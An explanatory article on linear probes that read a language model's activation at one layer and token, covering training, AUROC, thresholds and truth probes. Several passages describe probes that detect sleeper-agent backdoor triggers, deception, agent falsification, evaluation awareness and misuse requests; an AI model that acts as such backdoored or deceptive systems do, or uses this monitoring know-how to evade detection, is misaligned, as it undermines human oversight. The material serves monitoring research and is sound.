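# Linear probes that read one layer at one token: how they work and what they miss

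## What does a probe read at one layer and one token?

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. The property might be whether an answer is false, or whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, without changing the model. The simplest common form uses only the numbers from one layer at one position in the text. Whether those numbers are enough depends on what information they contain, and therefore on how the model moves information between layers and positions.

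### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each token keeps its own vector throughout, and each layer computes an update and adds it to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and every layer reads from it and writes to it.

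In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ does this:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ holds the vectors from the layer below, and $h'_\ell$ holds those vectors after the attention update. The vector for a token after layer 20 is therefore its starting vector plus everything the first 20 layers added at that position.

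The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward part) works on each position separately. Attention is the only component that carries information between tokens, and in the models behind chat assistants it carries information only forward. An attention head reads the current position and earlier ones, never later ones (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026).

A probe therefore cannot use information from tokens that come after the one it reads. In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the vector at "Australia" cannot depend on "Sydney" at any layer, so a probe there returns the same score whether the sentence ends in Sydney or Canberra, however it is trained. A probe at the last token might be able to tell the two sentences apart. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) gives the usual argument for reading there: attention gives the last token of a prompt access to every token before it,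 and the model produces the next token from the last token's vector.

The last token could receive almost anything from earlier in the text, but it may not have received the information a probe is looking for. Attention heads copy selectively, and the vector has limited room. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have written to the stream. They also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads remove information from the stream, where it would otherwise stay.

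### The activation tensor

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer; here it means the state of the residual stream once the layer has made its additions. Collect the activations for every layer and every token of a text and they form a block of $L \times N \times D$ numbers, with $L$ layers, $N$ tokens and $D$ entries in each vector. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, call this block the activation tensor. They compare it to an image: layers and tokens are the height and width, and the $D$ entries at each spot play the part of the colour channels of a pixel. (Their own tensor covers only the tokens of the model's response, but the definition extends to the prompt without trouble.)

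Consider a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, and a text of 100 tokens. Its activation tensor contains

$$32 \times 100 \times 4{,}096 = 13{,}107{,}200$$

numbers, about 13.1 million. A probe that reads one layer-token pair, or location, sees 4,096 of them, which is one in 3,200. In the image analogy it classifies a picture of 3,200 pixels by looking at one pixel, always in the same place. If the text grows to 10,000 tokens the share falls to one in 320,000.

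That ratio understates how much information a single location holds, because the activations are far from independent. Each layer's vector is the previous layer's vector plus an update, so neighbouring layers overlap heavily. Attention also moves information from earlier tokens into later ones.

Reading only one layer at one token also saves memory. Bar-Shalom and colleagues calculate that a model with 50 layers and 4,096 dimensions, at two bytes per number, produces about 0.2 gigabytes of activations for one text of 512 tokens and 12.8 gigabytes for a batch of 64 texts. A single vector from the same model takes up eight kilobytes.

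### What "linear" rules out

Write $h$ for the activation at the chosen location. A linear probe has one weight for each entry and one constant, which it learns from labelled examples, and its score is

$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_Dh_D + b.$$

For activations with 4,096 dimensions, the probe has 4,097 learned numbers, one weight per dimension plus a bias. The user picks a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the threshold divides that space in two with a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction.

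A linear probe reads a direction in the residual stream, whose individual entries need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Because the probe takes a weighted sum of all the entries, it can pick up any direction, including those that don't line up with any single entry.

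A linear probe cannot make one feature's effect on the score depend on the value of another feature. Suppose an activation's component along one direction is +1 when a claim is true and −1 when it is false, and its component along a second direction is +1 when the speaker affirms the claim and −1 when the speaker denies it. The speaker is wrong exactly when the two components differ. A probe with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and bias $b$ gives the two "wrong" cases the scores $w_1 - w_2 + b$ and $-w_1 + w_2 + b$, which add up to $2b$. The two "right" cases score $w_1 + w_2 + b$ and $-w_1 - w_2 + b$, which also add up to $2b$. Putting both wrong cases above a threshold and both right cases below it would require the wrong cases to have the larger sum, so no choice of weights can separate them, even though the activation contains all the information needed to do so.

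A nonlinear probe, such as a small MLP, can solve this easily. A linear probe can solve it only at a higher layer, and only if the model has by then computed the disagreement and written it to the residual stream as a separate direction.

How often models represent concepts as directions is an open question. Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of the "linear representation hypothesis". The strong version holds that directions are the best description of every concept in a model, and the weaker version holds that this is true of some concepts. The success of linear probes across many models and properties supports the weaker version, but several documented cases of nonlinear representation are evidence against the strong one.

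A linear probe can read one activation or many. The linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) applies the same weights to every token at one layer and averages the scores, which is a form of pooling. A single-location probe reads only the activation at one fixed location. The most familiar kind is the last-token probe, which reads the activation at the final token of the text or response.

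### How to grade a probe

At a given threshold, a probe's true positive rate is the share of real cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either, so neither rate means much without the other.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a probe ranks positive examples above negative ones without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the area under it equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.0. Some papers call it AUC or report it on a scale from 0 to 100.

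An AUROC can be computed by hand from five examples. Suppose a probe for false answers gives two false answers the scores 1.1 and 0.3, and three correct answers the scores 0.5, −0.4 and −1.0. There are six ways to pair a false answer with a correct one. The false answer at 1.1 scores higher than all three correct answers, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With a threshold of 0, the probe flags both false answers (a true positive rate of 100%) and wrongly flags one of the three correct answers. Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes that false positive, but the probe then misses one of the two false answers.

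AUROC is convenient for comparing probes, but it can make them look better than they are in two ways. First, it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rises by the same amount on new data, the AUROC stays the same, but the false positive rate at the old threshold may rise sharply. Second, it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose 20 of 1,000 harmless requests score above every harmful request, and the other 980 score below every harmful request. The AUROC is 0.98, but any threshold that keeps the false positive rate under 2% misses all the harmful requests.

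People who build probes for practical use therefore have to choose a threshold and decide which mistakes are worse. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted combination of false positives and missed attacks on a validation set. They gave the most weight to false positives on benign requests unrelated to cybersecurity.

### From diagnosis to detection

Researchers first used probes to study what models encode. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word embeddings (one fixed vector for each word) to see which grammatical and semantic properties they encoded. Computer vision researchers had the same idea at about the same time. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image model and suggested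 thinking of these classifiers as thermometers placed throughout the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last intermediate layer they measured, falling at almost every step.

Alain and Bengio explain that result by saying that the network rearranges the information in an image until a linear classifier can use it. Processing an image cannot add information about it, so the deepest layer contains no more information about the image than the input did. Their probes measured how accessible a property was, and a layer may contain a property that a linear probe cannot detect. In a transformer, the limit on information applies to a layer as a whole, across all its tokens. The information at one token position can grow with depth, because attention brings in information from earlier positions. If a last-token probe improves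 from layer 5 to layer 15, the information may be better arranged or newly arrived, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

A probe used for this kind of diagnosis should be simple. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed why in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech, then trained probes of the same design on a control task that gave each word type a random label. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising each word's label.

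| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control-task accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are practically tied on the real task, but the MLP could learn meaningless labels almost as well as parts of speech, so its score of 97.3 is poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang add that probes were restricted to a single vector or a pair of vectors for the same reason they were kept simple, which was to ensure that the model deserved the credit for a high score. Belinkov reports a counterargument from Pimentel and colleagues, who held that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. Belinkov's own main caution is that even a clear success does not show that the model uses the property the probe found.

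Later work used probes to monitor models. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then to misbehave. A linear detector on the final token's activation identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%. Bar-Shalom and colleagues use probes to detect wrong answers. Kramár and colleagues built theirs to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the misuse probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini, its main language model. Much of the appeal is that the model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself.

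The standard for judging a probe depends on its purpose. Someone running a misuse filter doesn't need to know whether a correct alarm comes from what the model represents or from what the probe learned in training, and Barez and colleagues accept that a filter can work without explaining the mechanism behind the behaviour it flags. If an MLP catches more attacks on new data at the same false positive rate, that is a reason to use it, and the same applies to reading more tokens or layers. Simplicity still has some practical value, since a probe with fewer weights needs fewer labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang's worry about memorising also applies in another form, because a detector that has learned the vocabulary of its training set may fail on an attack phrased in other words. Both concerns are about accuracy and can be settled by testing on new data.

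The original reason for restricting what a probe reads does not apply to detectors, but the restriction has largely remained. Bar-Shalom and colleagues observe that many detectors still give a linear classifier only the activation at one token in one layer.

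## How is a single-location probe trained?

To train a single-location probe, researchers collect labelled texts, run the language model over each one, save one activation per text and fit a linear classifier to the saved activations. They then choose a threshold and test the probe on texts not used for fitting. These steps are standard statistics, but an activation has thousands of entries and researchers often have fewer examples than that, which complicates the fitting.

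### Labelled texts

Some of the texts have the property and the others lack it. The two classes should differ in as little else as possible, because the fit will use any difference that separates them. One dataset in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", with one true and one false statement for each city. Marks and Tegmark drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. Otherwise, statements ending in "China" would have been true more often than not, and a probe could have scored well by detecting that word.

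Deception is harder to label. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, took 306 true facts and wrote each one twice as an assistant's reply, once under instructions describing an honest assistant and once under instructions describing a deceptive one. They cut the last five words of each reply so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. The instructions reveal the label, so the probes read only the unfinished reply, which is identical in both versions. Any difference in its activations must therefore come from the instructions, through attention. The labels are exact, but they record whether the model was told to deceive, not whether it lied.

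For error detection, the labels depend on the model as well as the text. Bar-Shalom and colleagues had each model answer questions and compared its responses with reference answers, so one model's answer to a question can be correct while another's is incorrect.

Before fitting the probe, researchers set aside some of the texts, commonly 20%, for testing. Near-duplicates have to stay on the same side of this split. If the honest version of a fact is in the training set and the deceptive version is in the test set, the test score is weak evidence of how well the probe works on new facts.

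### From text to vector

To collect the training data, researchers run each text through the model once, with its weights frozen, and save the activation at the chosen location. If there are 4,000 texts and each activation has 4,096 dimensions, this produces a table of 4,000 rows and 4,096 columns, plus a column of labels. The texts can come from a different model. For example, *AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed GLM's activations at layer 27.

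The next step is usually to standardise each column:

$$z_j = \frac{h_j - m_j}{s_j}$$

Here $m_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of entry $j$ over the training texts. The probe stores both and applies them unchanged to every new text.

Standardising matters because the fit penalises large weights, and an entry with tiny values needs a large weight to have any effect. Scales also differ between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the average variance per dimension within a class at about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A penalty that suits one model's raw activations would be useless for the other's. From here on, $h$ stands for the standardised activation.

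### Logistic regression

The most common fitting method is logistic regression, which turns the probe's score into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1, and a score of zero becomes 0.5. Take an activation with three entries instead of 4,096, with $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $b = -0.5$ and $h = (0.8, 0.2, 0.4)$. The score is

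$$2(0.8) - 1(0.2) + 0.5(0.4) - 0.5 = 1.1,$$

and $\sigma(1.1)$ is about 0.75.

Training adjusts the weights to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which measures how much the probabilities disagree with the labels. For a single text, the loss is $-\log p$ if the text has the property and $-\log(1-p)$ if it lacks it. The loss for the text in the example is 0.29 in the first case and 1.39 in the second. A confident mistake produces a much larger loss, such as 4.6 when $p = 0.99$ and the text lacks the property.

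The fitting program lowers the loss in steps. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights is $(p - y)h$, where the label $y$ is 1 or 0. If the example text has the property, $p - y$ is −0.25, so a step of size 1 adds $0.25h$ to the weights and 0.25 to the constant. The weights become (2.2, −0.95, 0.6) and the constant becomes −0.25, which raises the text's score to 1.56 and its probability to 0.83.

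Over $n$ texts, the program minimises the average loss plus an L2 penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a chosen strength $\lambda$:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

With the penalty, this function has a single lowest point, so any program that minimizes it correctly ends up with the same probe. Bajwa and Poesio used $\lambda = 10$, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of deception probes, found $\lambda = 1$ best. The two values are directly comparable only if both programs scale the loss in the same way, since some programs sum the loss over the texts and others average it.

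### Class means as an alternative

A simpler method needs no optimisation. It averages the activations of each class and uses the difference between the two averages as the weights:

$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

A mean-difference probe ignores how the entries vary within each class. Suppose an activation has two entries, and texts with the property average 1 higher on the first and no higher on the second. Within each class, both entries have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The mean difference is (1, 0), so the probe ignores the second entry, and for bell-shaped data its AUROC is 0.76. But the second entry tracks most of the noise in the first, so a probe with weights (1, −0.8) can subtract that noise and reach 0.88. Standardising would not have found these weights, because it rescales each entry separately.

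Linear discriminant analysis finds them by correcting the mean difference with $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix within the classes, which records how much each entry varies and how each pair of entries varies together:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

If the activations spread equally in all directions within each class, the correction changes only the length of $w$, so the two methods give the same direction. The directions usually differ when some other feature varies within the classes along a direction that overlaps with the mean difference.

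Logistic regression usually finds a direction close to the difference between the class means, corrected for covariance. Marks and Tegmark prove that the two directions coincide given unlimited data and bell-shaped classes that share one covariance matrix. Real probes are trained on limited data. If a flat boundary can separate the training classes perfectly and the regularization penalty is very weak, logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The few texts closest to the boundary then determine the direction, whereas every text counts equally towards its class mean.

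Limited data also causes trouble for discriminant analysis, because the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse when there are fewer texts than dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker solved this by adding a multiple of the identity matrix, replacing $\Sigma^{-1}$ with $(\Sigma + \alpha I)^{-1}$. A very large $\alpha$ gives the plain mean difference, while a small one applies nearly the full correction. They tested this on three models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, reading the last token of each text. The best probes had $\alpha$ close to the average variance within a class, and their AUROC on held-out texts was between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain mean difference.

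However, Marks and Tegmark found the plain mean difference about as accurate as logistic regression on their larger models. One likely reason is that their statements follow templates and so vary little within a class, while the reviews and answers that Sadeghi and Becker used vary in many ways. Another is that Marks and Tegmark tested the plain version on datasets other than the one used to compute it. The correction is tuned to the covariance of the training texts, which new texts may not share.

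The results from Bajwa and Poesio's last-token probes fit the second explanation. For detecting deception, logistic regression did better than the mean difference on held-out texts from the training set (0.996 against 0.948) but worse on texts from other sources (0.571 against 0.696). For detecting high-stakes conversations, the two methods scored almost the same on texts from other sources (0.687 and 0.686). Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer by its mean-difference score, which gives that method a slight advantage. Even so, logistic regression is the safer choice only when the probe will be used on texts similar to its training texts.

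No training method helps when the two classes have the same mean activation. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues (2023) showing that the best linear predictor then gives every text the same score, under cross-entropy or any other convex loss. This happens in the example of the speaker who affirms or denies a true or false claim, where the two "wrong" activations average to (0, 0), and so do the two "right" ones.

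### Why training accuracy proves little

A probe with 4,096 dimensions can fit 4,000 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Requiring a score of +1 for each positive example and −1 for each negative one gives one linear equation per example. In $D$ dimensions, the probe has $D + 1$ adjustable numbers, so it can satisfy up to $D + 1$ such equations if the points are in general position, which roughly means that they don't line up by coincidence. In a plane, for example, a straight line can separate three points coloured red or blue in all eight possible colourings, unless the points lie on one line.

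Collecting a few thousand more examples doesn't solve the problem. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, recount a result by Thomas Cover for labels assigned by coin toss. In large problems, a flat boundary almost surely separates the two classes if there are more than half as many dimensions as examples. With 4,096 dimensions, that covers up to about 8,190 examples. Unbalanced classes are even easier to separate. When 90% of the labels fall in one class, Candès and Sur put the critical ratio of dimensions to examples at 0.255 for normally distributed data, so a 4,096-dimensional probe could fit about 16,000 meaningless labels without a mistake. If the labels depend on the activations, the classes stay separable in even larger samples.

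Logistic regression without a penalty also has no best solution when the training texts can be perfectly separated. Once every text is on its correct side, doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles every score and moves every probability closer to its label, so the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. The L2 penalty fixes this by adding a term to the loss that grows with the weights. Many directions fit the training set, and the penalty leads to one with small weights, which reacts less to quirks of individual texts. Training accuracy is still uninformative, because a weakly penalised probe can separate random labels.

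Researchers choose the strength of the penalty by fitting the probe at several strengths and comparing the results on texts not used for fitting. The exact value may not matter much. In one of Sadeghi and Becker's runs on truthfulness, AUROC fell by only 0.0065 when $\alpha$, which plays a similar role, was set to ten times its best value.

Testing on held-out texts shows whether a probe has merely memorised its labels, because a probe fitted to random binary labels will be right about half the time on new texts. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a shuffled-label control as a routine check. The control permutes the training labels, leaves the activations and test labels unchanged, and refits the probe. If the test score stays well above chance, something other than the link between activations and labels is producing it.

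Held-out scores also show whether the training set is too small. *Before the Choice* (2026) fitted probes to 5,376-dimensional activations. As the number of training examples rose from about 218 to 421 and then 852, the score on a control task rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752. A linear probe could fit all three training sets perfectly, so training accuracy would not have revealed the improvement. So if a probe trained on 200 examples fails, that is weak evidence that the information is missing. *Excess Separability* (2026) also notes that a negative result applies only to what a linear probe can decode at the place it reads.

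Testing on held-out data from the same source can overstate how well a probe works, because that data contains the same shortcuts as the training set. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained separate probes on 80% of each of ten deception datasets and tested them on the remaining 20%. Nine of the ten reached an AUROC of at least 0.993. Scores like these may reflect deception or some other difference between a dataset's deceptive and honest examples. These probes averaged over many tokens, but probes that read one token have the same problem.

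One way to check whether a probe has learned only surface differences between texts is to see how well a classifier does without the activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which looked for signs that a model represents a prompt as a test, compared its probes with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. *Excess Separability* calls for a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of texts. A comparison with random directions is much easier to pass. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random directions stayed near an AUROC of 0.5 at every layer of six models, while trained last-token probes reached 0.7 or more. This rules out a flaw in the test set that would make any direction succeed, but a probe that had learned only prompt length would also pass.

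### Setting the threshold

A probability of 0.5 is the natural threshold only if the classes are as common in use as in training and false positives and false negatives are equally bad. Suppose half the training texts were positive, but only one text in 100 is positive in use. A predicted probability of 0.75 then means odds of 3 to 1 in the training mix but 3 to 99 in use, which is a probability of about 3%.

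A safer method is to ignore the probabilities and set the threshold from the scores of held-out negatives. To flag at most 2% of harmless texts, a researcher takes the score that only 2% of them exceed. *AgentDecept* did this with neutral turns in its transcripts. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but caught 56.8% of falsification cases at the 2% threshold and only 18.9% at 1%.

Setting a strict threshold requires many negative examples. With 200 held-out negatives, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on the two or three highest scores, so one unusual text can change it a lot. After setting the threshold, the researcher freezes the probe and runs it on a final test set that wasn't used to choose the weights, the penalty or the threshold.

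### Which token to read

The position of the token determines what the activation can depend on.

| Position | The activation can depend on | It cannot depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The whole prompt | Any of the response |
| First response token | The prompt and that token | The rest of the response |
| Last response token | The prompt and the whole response | Anything that follows the response |
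| Final punctuation of a statement | The statement and all text before it | Anything after the statement |

A probe at the last prompt token can warn of a likely error before the model has written anything. If the model answers one question five times and gets three answers right, all five answers share the same activation at that token. The probe can estimate how often the model will be wrong, but it can't tell which of the five answers are wrong. Sadeghi and Becker used labels that suit this limit because each one covers a whole question. They collected six answers to each question and trained the probe to predict whether none would be correct.

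Probing at the first response token adds only that token to the evidence from the prompt. The token may be the whole answer if the answer is one word, but a longer answer may begin with an uninformative word such as "The".

A probe that scores a finished response usually reads the last response token. This token can be a word, a full stop or a formatting marker that closes the turn, and it may fall mid-sentence if the response hit a length limit. A probe trained on one kind of ending may behave differently on another, so the rule for picking the token has to be the same in training and in use.

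Reading the final punctuation avoids some of this variation. Marks and Tegmark read the full stop at the end of each statement, after finding that activations around the end of the statement influenced whether the model went on to call it true. When they read the last word instead, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false. A full stop is the same token every time. However, they saw LLaMA-2-70B gather information there for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations.

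Researchers can also append text to the response and read a token in that text. For one probe, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) appends the question "Was your last response deceptive?", fills in the answer "No", and reads the final token. The model has to process a few extra tokens, but attention at those tokens can gather information with the question already in context.

### The sweep over layers and tokens

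Besides the token position, researchers must choose a layer, and they usually do this by trying many. A full sweep trains a separate probe for every combination of layer and candidate token. Bar-Shalom and colleagues fitted a logistic regression at each layer for the first three and last three tokens of the response, which makes 192 probes for a 32-layer model on one dataset. They showed each probe's AUROC in a coloured grid of layers by tokens.

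Many sweeps vary only the layer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained mean-difference probes at 80 layers on each of six training sets, 480 in all, and kept the best one from each set. Bajwa and Poesio swept 32 layers by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training texts into five parts and scores each part with a probe trained on the other four. They picked layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and 20 for high-stakes conversations. The choice among layers 11 to 20 hardly mattered for deception, since all of them scored at least 0.996. They ran the sweep on activations averaged over many tokens but used the chosen layers for their last-token probes, for which other layers might have been better.

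Sadeghi and Becker instead fixed the layer in advance, at about 44% of each model's depth. When they later checked ten depths, the average AUROC at their chosen layer was within 0.004 of the best in every model. Fixing the layer also avoids the bias of picking the highest of 192 scores, because the highest score is partly luck unless the selected probe is tested on new data.

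## When is one vector enough?

A linear probe can classify a whole text from a single activation if the model has moved the relevant information to that token and represented the property along roughly the same direction across texts. Experiments on true and false statements show how both conditions can be met.

### How a verdict reaches one token

Marks and Tegmark located the information by patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another and measuring how the output changes. Their prompt listed statements about cities, each followed by "This statement is:" and a verdict. The last statement said that Chicago is in Canada, and the model had to supply the verdict. A second prompt replaced Chicago with Toronto, which made the statement true. They copied activations one at a time from the Toronto run into the same layer and position of the Chicago run, and recorded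 how far each copy shifted the model's output towards "TRUE".

In LLaMA-2-13B, the activations with a large effect formed three groups. The earliest group probably represented the city, and the latest encoded the model's answer. The middle group was at the last word of the statement and its full stop. Both prompts have the same tokens there ("Canada" and a full stop), so the activations could differ only because attention had carried information about the city from earlier tokens. Marks and Tegmark interpreted this group as representing whether the statement was true, and they trained their probes on it.

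*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that the context reaching a single activation is compressed and filtered. A probe on that activation therefore works only if the activation still contains the property the probe is meant to detect.

### Why one direction can serve many texts

A linear probe applies the same weights to every text, so it can detect falsehood only if falsehood shifts the activation in about the same way for a claim about Paris as for a claim about Rome. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a one-layer transformer to study how such a consistent shift could arise. They trained it on four-token sequences such as France, Paris, Italy, Rome. Both capitals are correct in a true sequence and random in a false one. A model that detects a false first pair can lower its prediction loss by assigning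 less probability to the correct capital in the second pair.

Real text has a weaker version of this pattern. Ravfogel and colleagues looked at a corpus of news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods occurred independently (0.09% of pairs against 0.044%).

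The trained toy model detects a false pair by cancellation. At the first capital, attention adds up contributions from the country and the capital. If all the contributions have equal strength, the sum is

$$\zeta = -e_x + e_{g^{-1}(y)} + u_{g(x)} - u_y.$$

Here $x$ is the country, $y$ is the capital in the text, $g(x)$ is the correct capital of $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the country that $y$ belongs to. Each $e$ or $u$ is a vector with a 1 in one entry and zeros elsewhere, with separate entries for countries and capitals. For France and Paris, the terms cancel to zero. For France and Rome, four entries of size 1 remain (France, Italy, Paris and Rome), so the squared length is 4.

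A linear probe could not use this sum directly. Swapping the capitals in the true pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome gives two false pairs. Each country and each capital contributes the same vector wherever it appears, so the two true pairs add up to the same total as the two false ones. No weights can therefore separate the true pairs from the false ones, for the same reason that no weights could detect the speaker who wrongly affirms or denies a claim.

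The model's rescaling step, which divides each vector by its length, solves the problem. Suppose the vector at the capital also has two entries of 1, one marking the position and one for the token itself. For a true pair the length is $\sqrt{2}$, so the position entry becomes 0.71. For a false pair the length is $\sqrt{6}$, so it becomes 0.41. The position entry, which was identical in every sequence before rescaling, now separates true from false for any country. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the toy model has a linear separator at this token with rescaling but not without it.

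Large models may compute truth in other ways, and their truth directions are less uniform. Marks and Tegmark plotted the main directions of variation in the models' activations. At layer 12 of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the direction for the same statements with "not" inserted. Statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions, so a probe using the first direction would rank the second kind backwards. In LLaMA-2-70B, the two kinds shared a direction.

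### Conditions for success

The text must settle the property no later than the token that the probe reads, since attention carries information only forward.

The property should also help the model predict what follows that token, since otherwise training does not encourage attention to bring the information there. In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy setting, when every training sequence was true and the model could learn where to attend, it soon attended only to the current token, so information about the earlier pair no longer reached the vector. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares probes that predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions from the model's written reasoning. A linear probe reached 31.85% accuracy at its best layer, compared with 25% for guessing among four options, and it beat chance only in the later layers and near the end of the reasoning. An attention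 probe, which learns how to weight many tokens, reached 87.98%. Both probes used the same training settings, which may have suited the linear one badly, but its low accuracy also fits the explanation above, since most words in a chain of reasoning can be predicted without knowing the final answer.

The end of a prompt is a better place to find information about the reply. Sadeghi and Becker read the last prompt token to predict whether a model would fail to produce a correct answer in six attempts, and their probes reached an AUROC between 0.915 and 0.945 in three models. The models could reply "I don't know", and questions that got this reply made up 68% to 92% of the positive class. The probes were therefore mostly predicting whether the model would decline to answer, which it has to choose with its first word. They did less well at separating wrong answers that a model gives consistently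 from wrong answers that change between attempts, a distinction that affects the first word less directly. On this task, the probe did no better in any model than the entropy of the first answer token, a simple measure of how uncertain the model is about its next word.

Asking about a concept in the prompt can also make a last-token probe for it more accurate. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) used probes to detect whether a sentence from a company report or news article concerned corporate governance. They gave the model each sentence alone or with a question about governance, which they worded in six ways. In all three models, the last-token probe was least accurate on the sentence alone, and the best wording raised its accuracy by 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points. The accuracy of a probe that averaged over tokens varied by only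 0.6 to 2.4 points across the seven prompts. With 500 test sentences, the margin of error on each score is about 3 points, so the agreement between models is better evidence than any single gain. Most of the wordings also defined governance, which may account for part of the improvement.

It helps if the token plays the same role in every example, as a full stop or the last word of a fixed question does, because variation in the token itself then adds no noise. But a probe can still work without this consistency. Sadeghi and Becker probed for sentiment in Yelp reviews and cut each review after 120 words, so longer reviews ended on an arbitrary word. Their probes still separated positive from negative reviews well.

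Finally, the text should be short or follow a template, so that attention has little to compress or can gather the same information from the same position each time. Hazenoot and colleagues tested longer texts by building ten-sentence paragraphs in which some sentences were about the environment. They scored each paragraph with probes trained on single sentences. In Gemma-4-31B, the rank correlation between the score and the number of environmental sentences was 0.80 for the last-token probe and 0.93 for the probe that averaged over tokens. The test favours averaging, which is suited to counting, but a last-token probe clearly loses some information about how much of a paragraph concerns the probed topic.

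### True and false statements

The early probes on true and false statements met all these conditions. Marks and Tegmark read one activation per statement, at layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B and at the final punctuation. Their templated statements were a few words long, and the last word determined whether each was true. According to a later post, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, they reported accuracy above 97% on each dataset when they trained and tested on the same one.

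In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose simple facts that the models were very likely to know, because they wanted to study how models represent truth. But a probe could also score well on such simple statements by detecting that a statement was likely. In the statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text, and in those about Spanish translations the correlation was 0.95. Negated statements help check for this, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false even though "France" is the most likely country to end it. For negated statements, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. In the discussion under the later post, one of the two researchers reported that truth probes in LLaMA-2-70B often still worked on negated statements.

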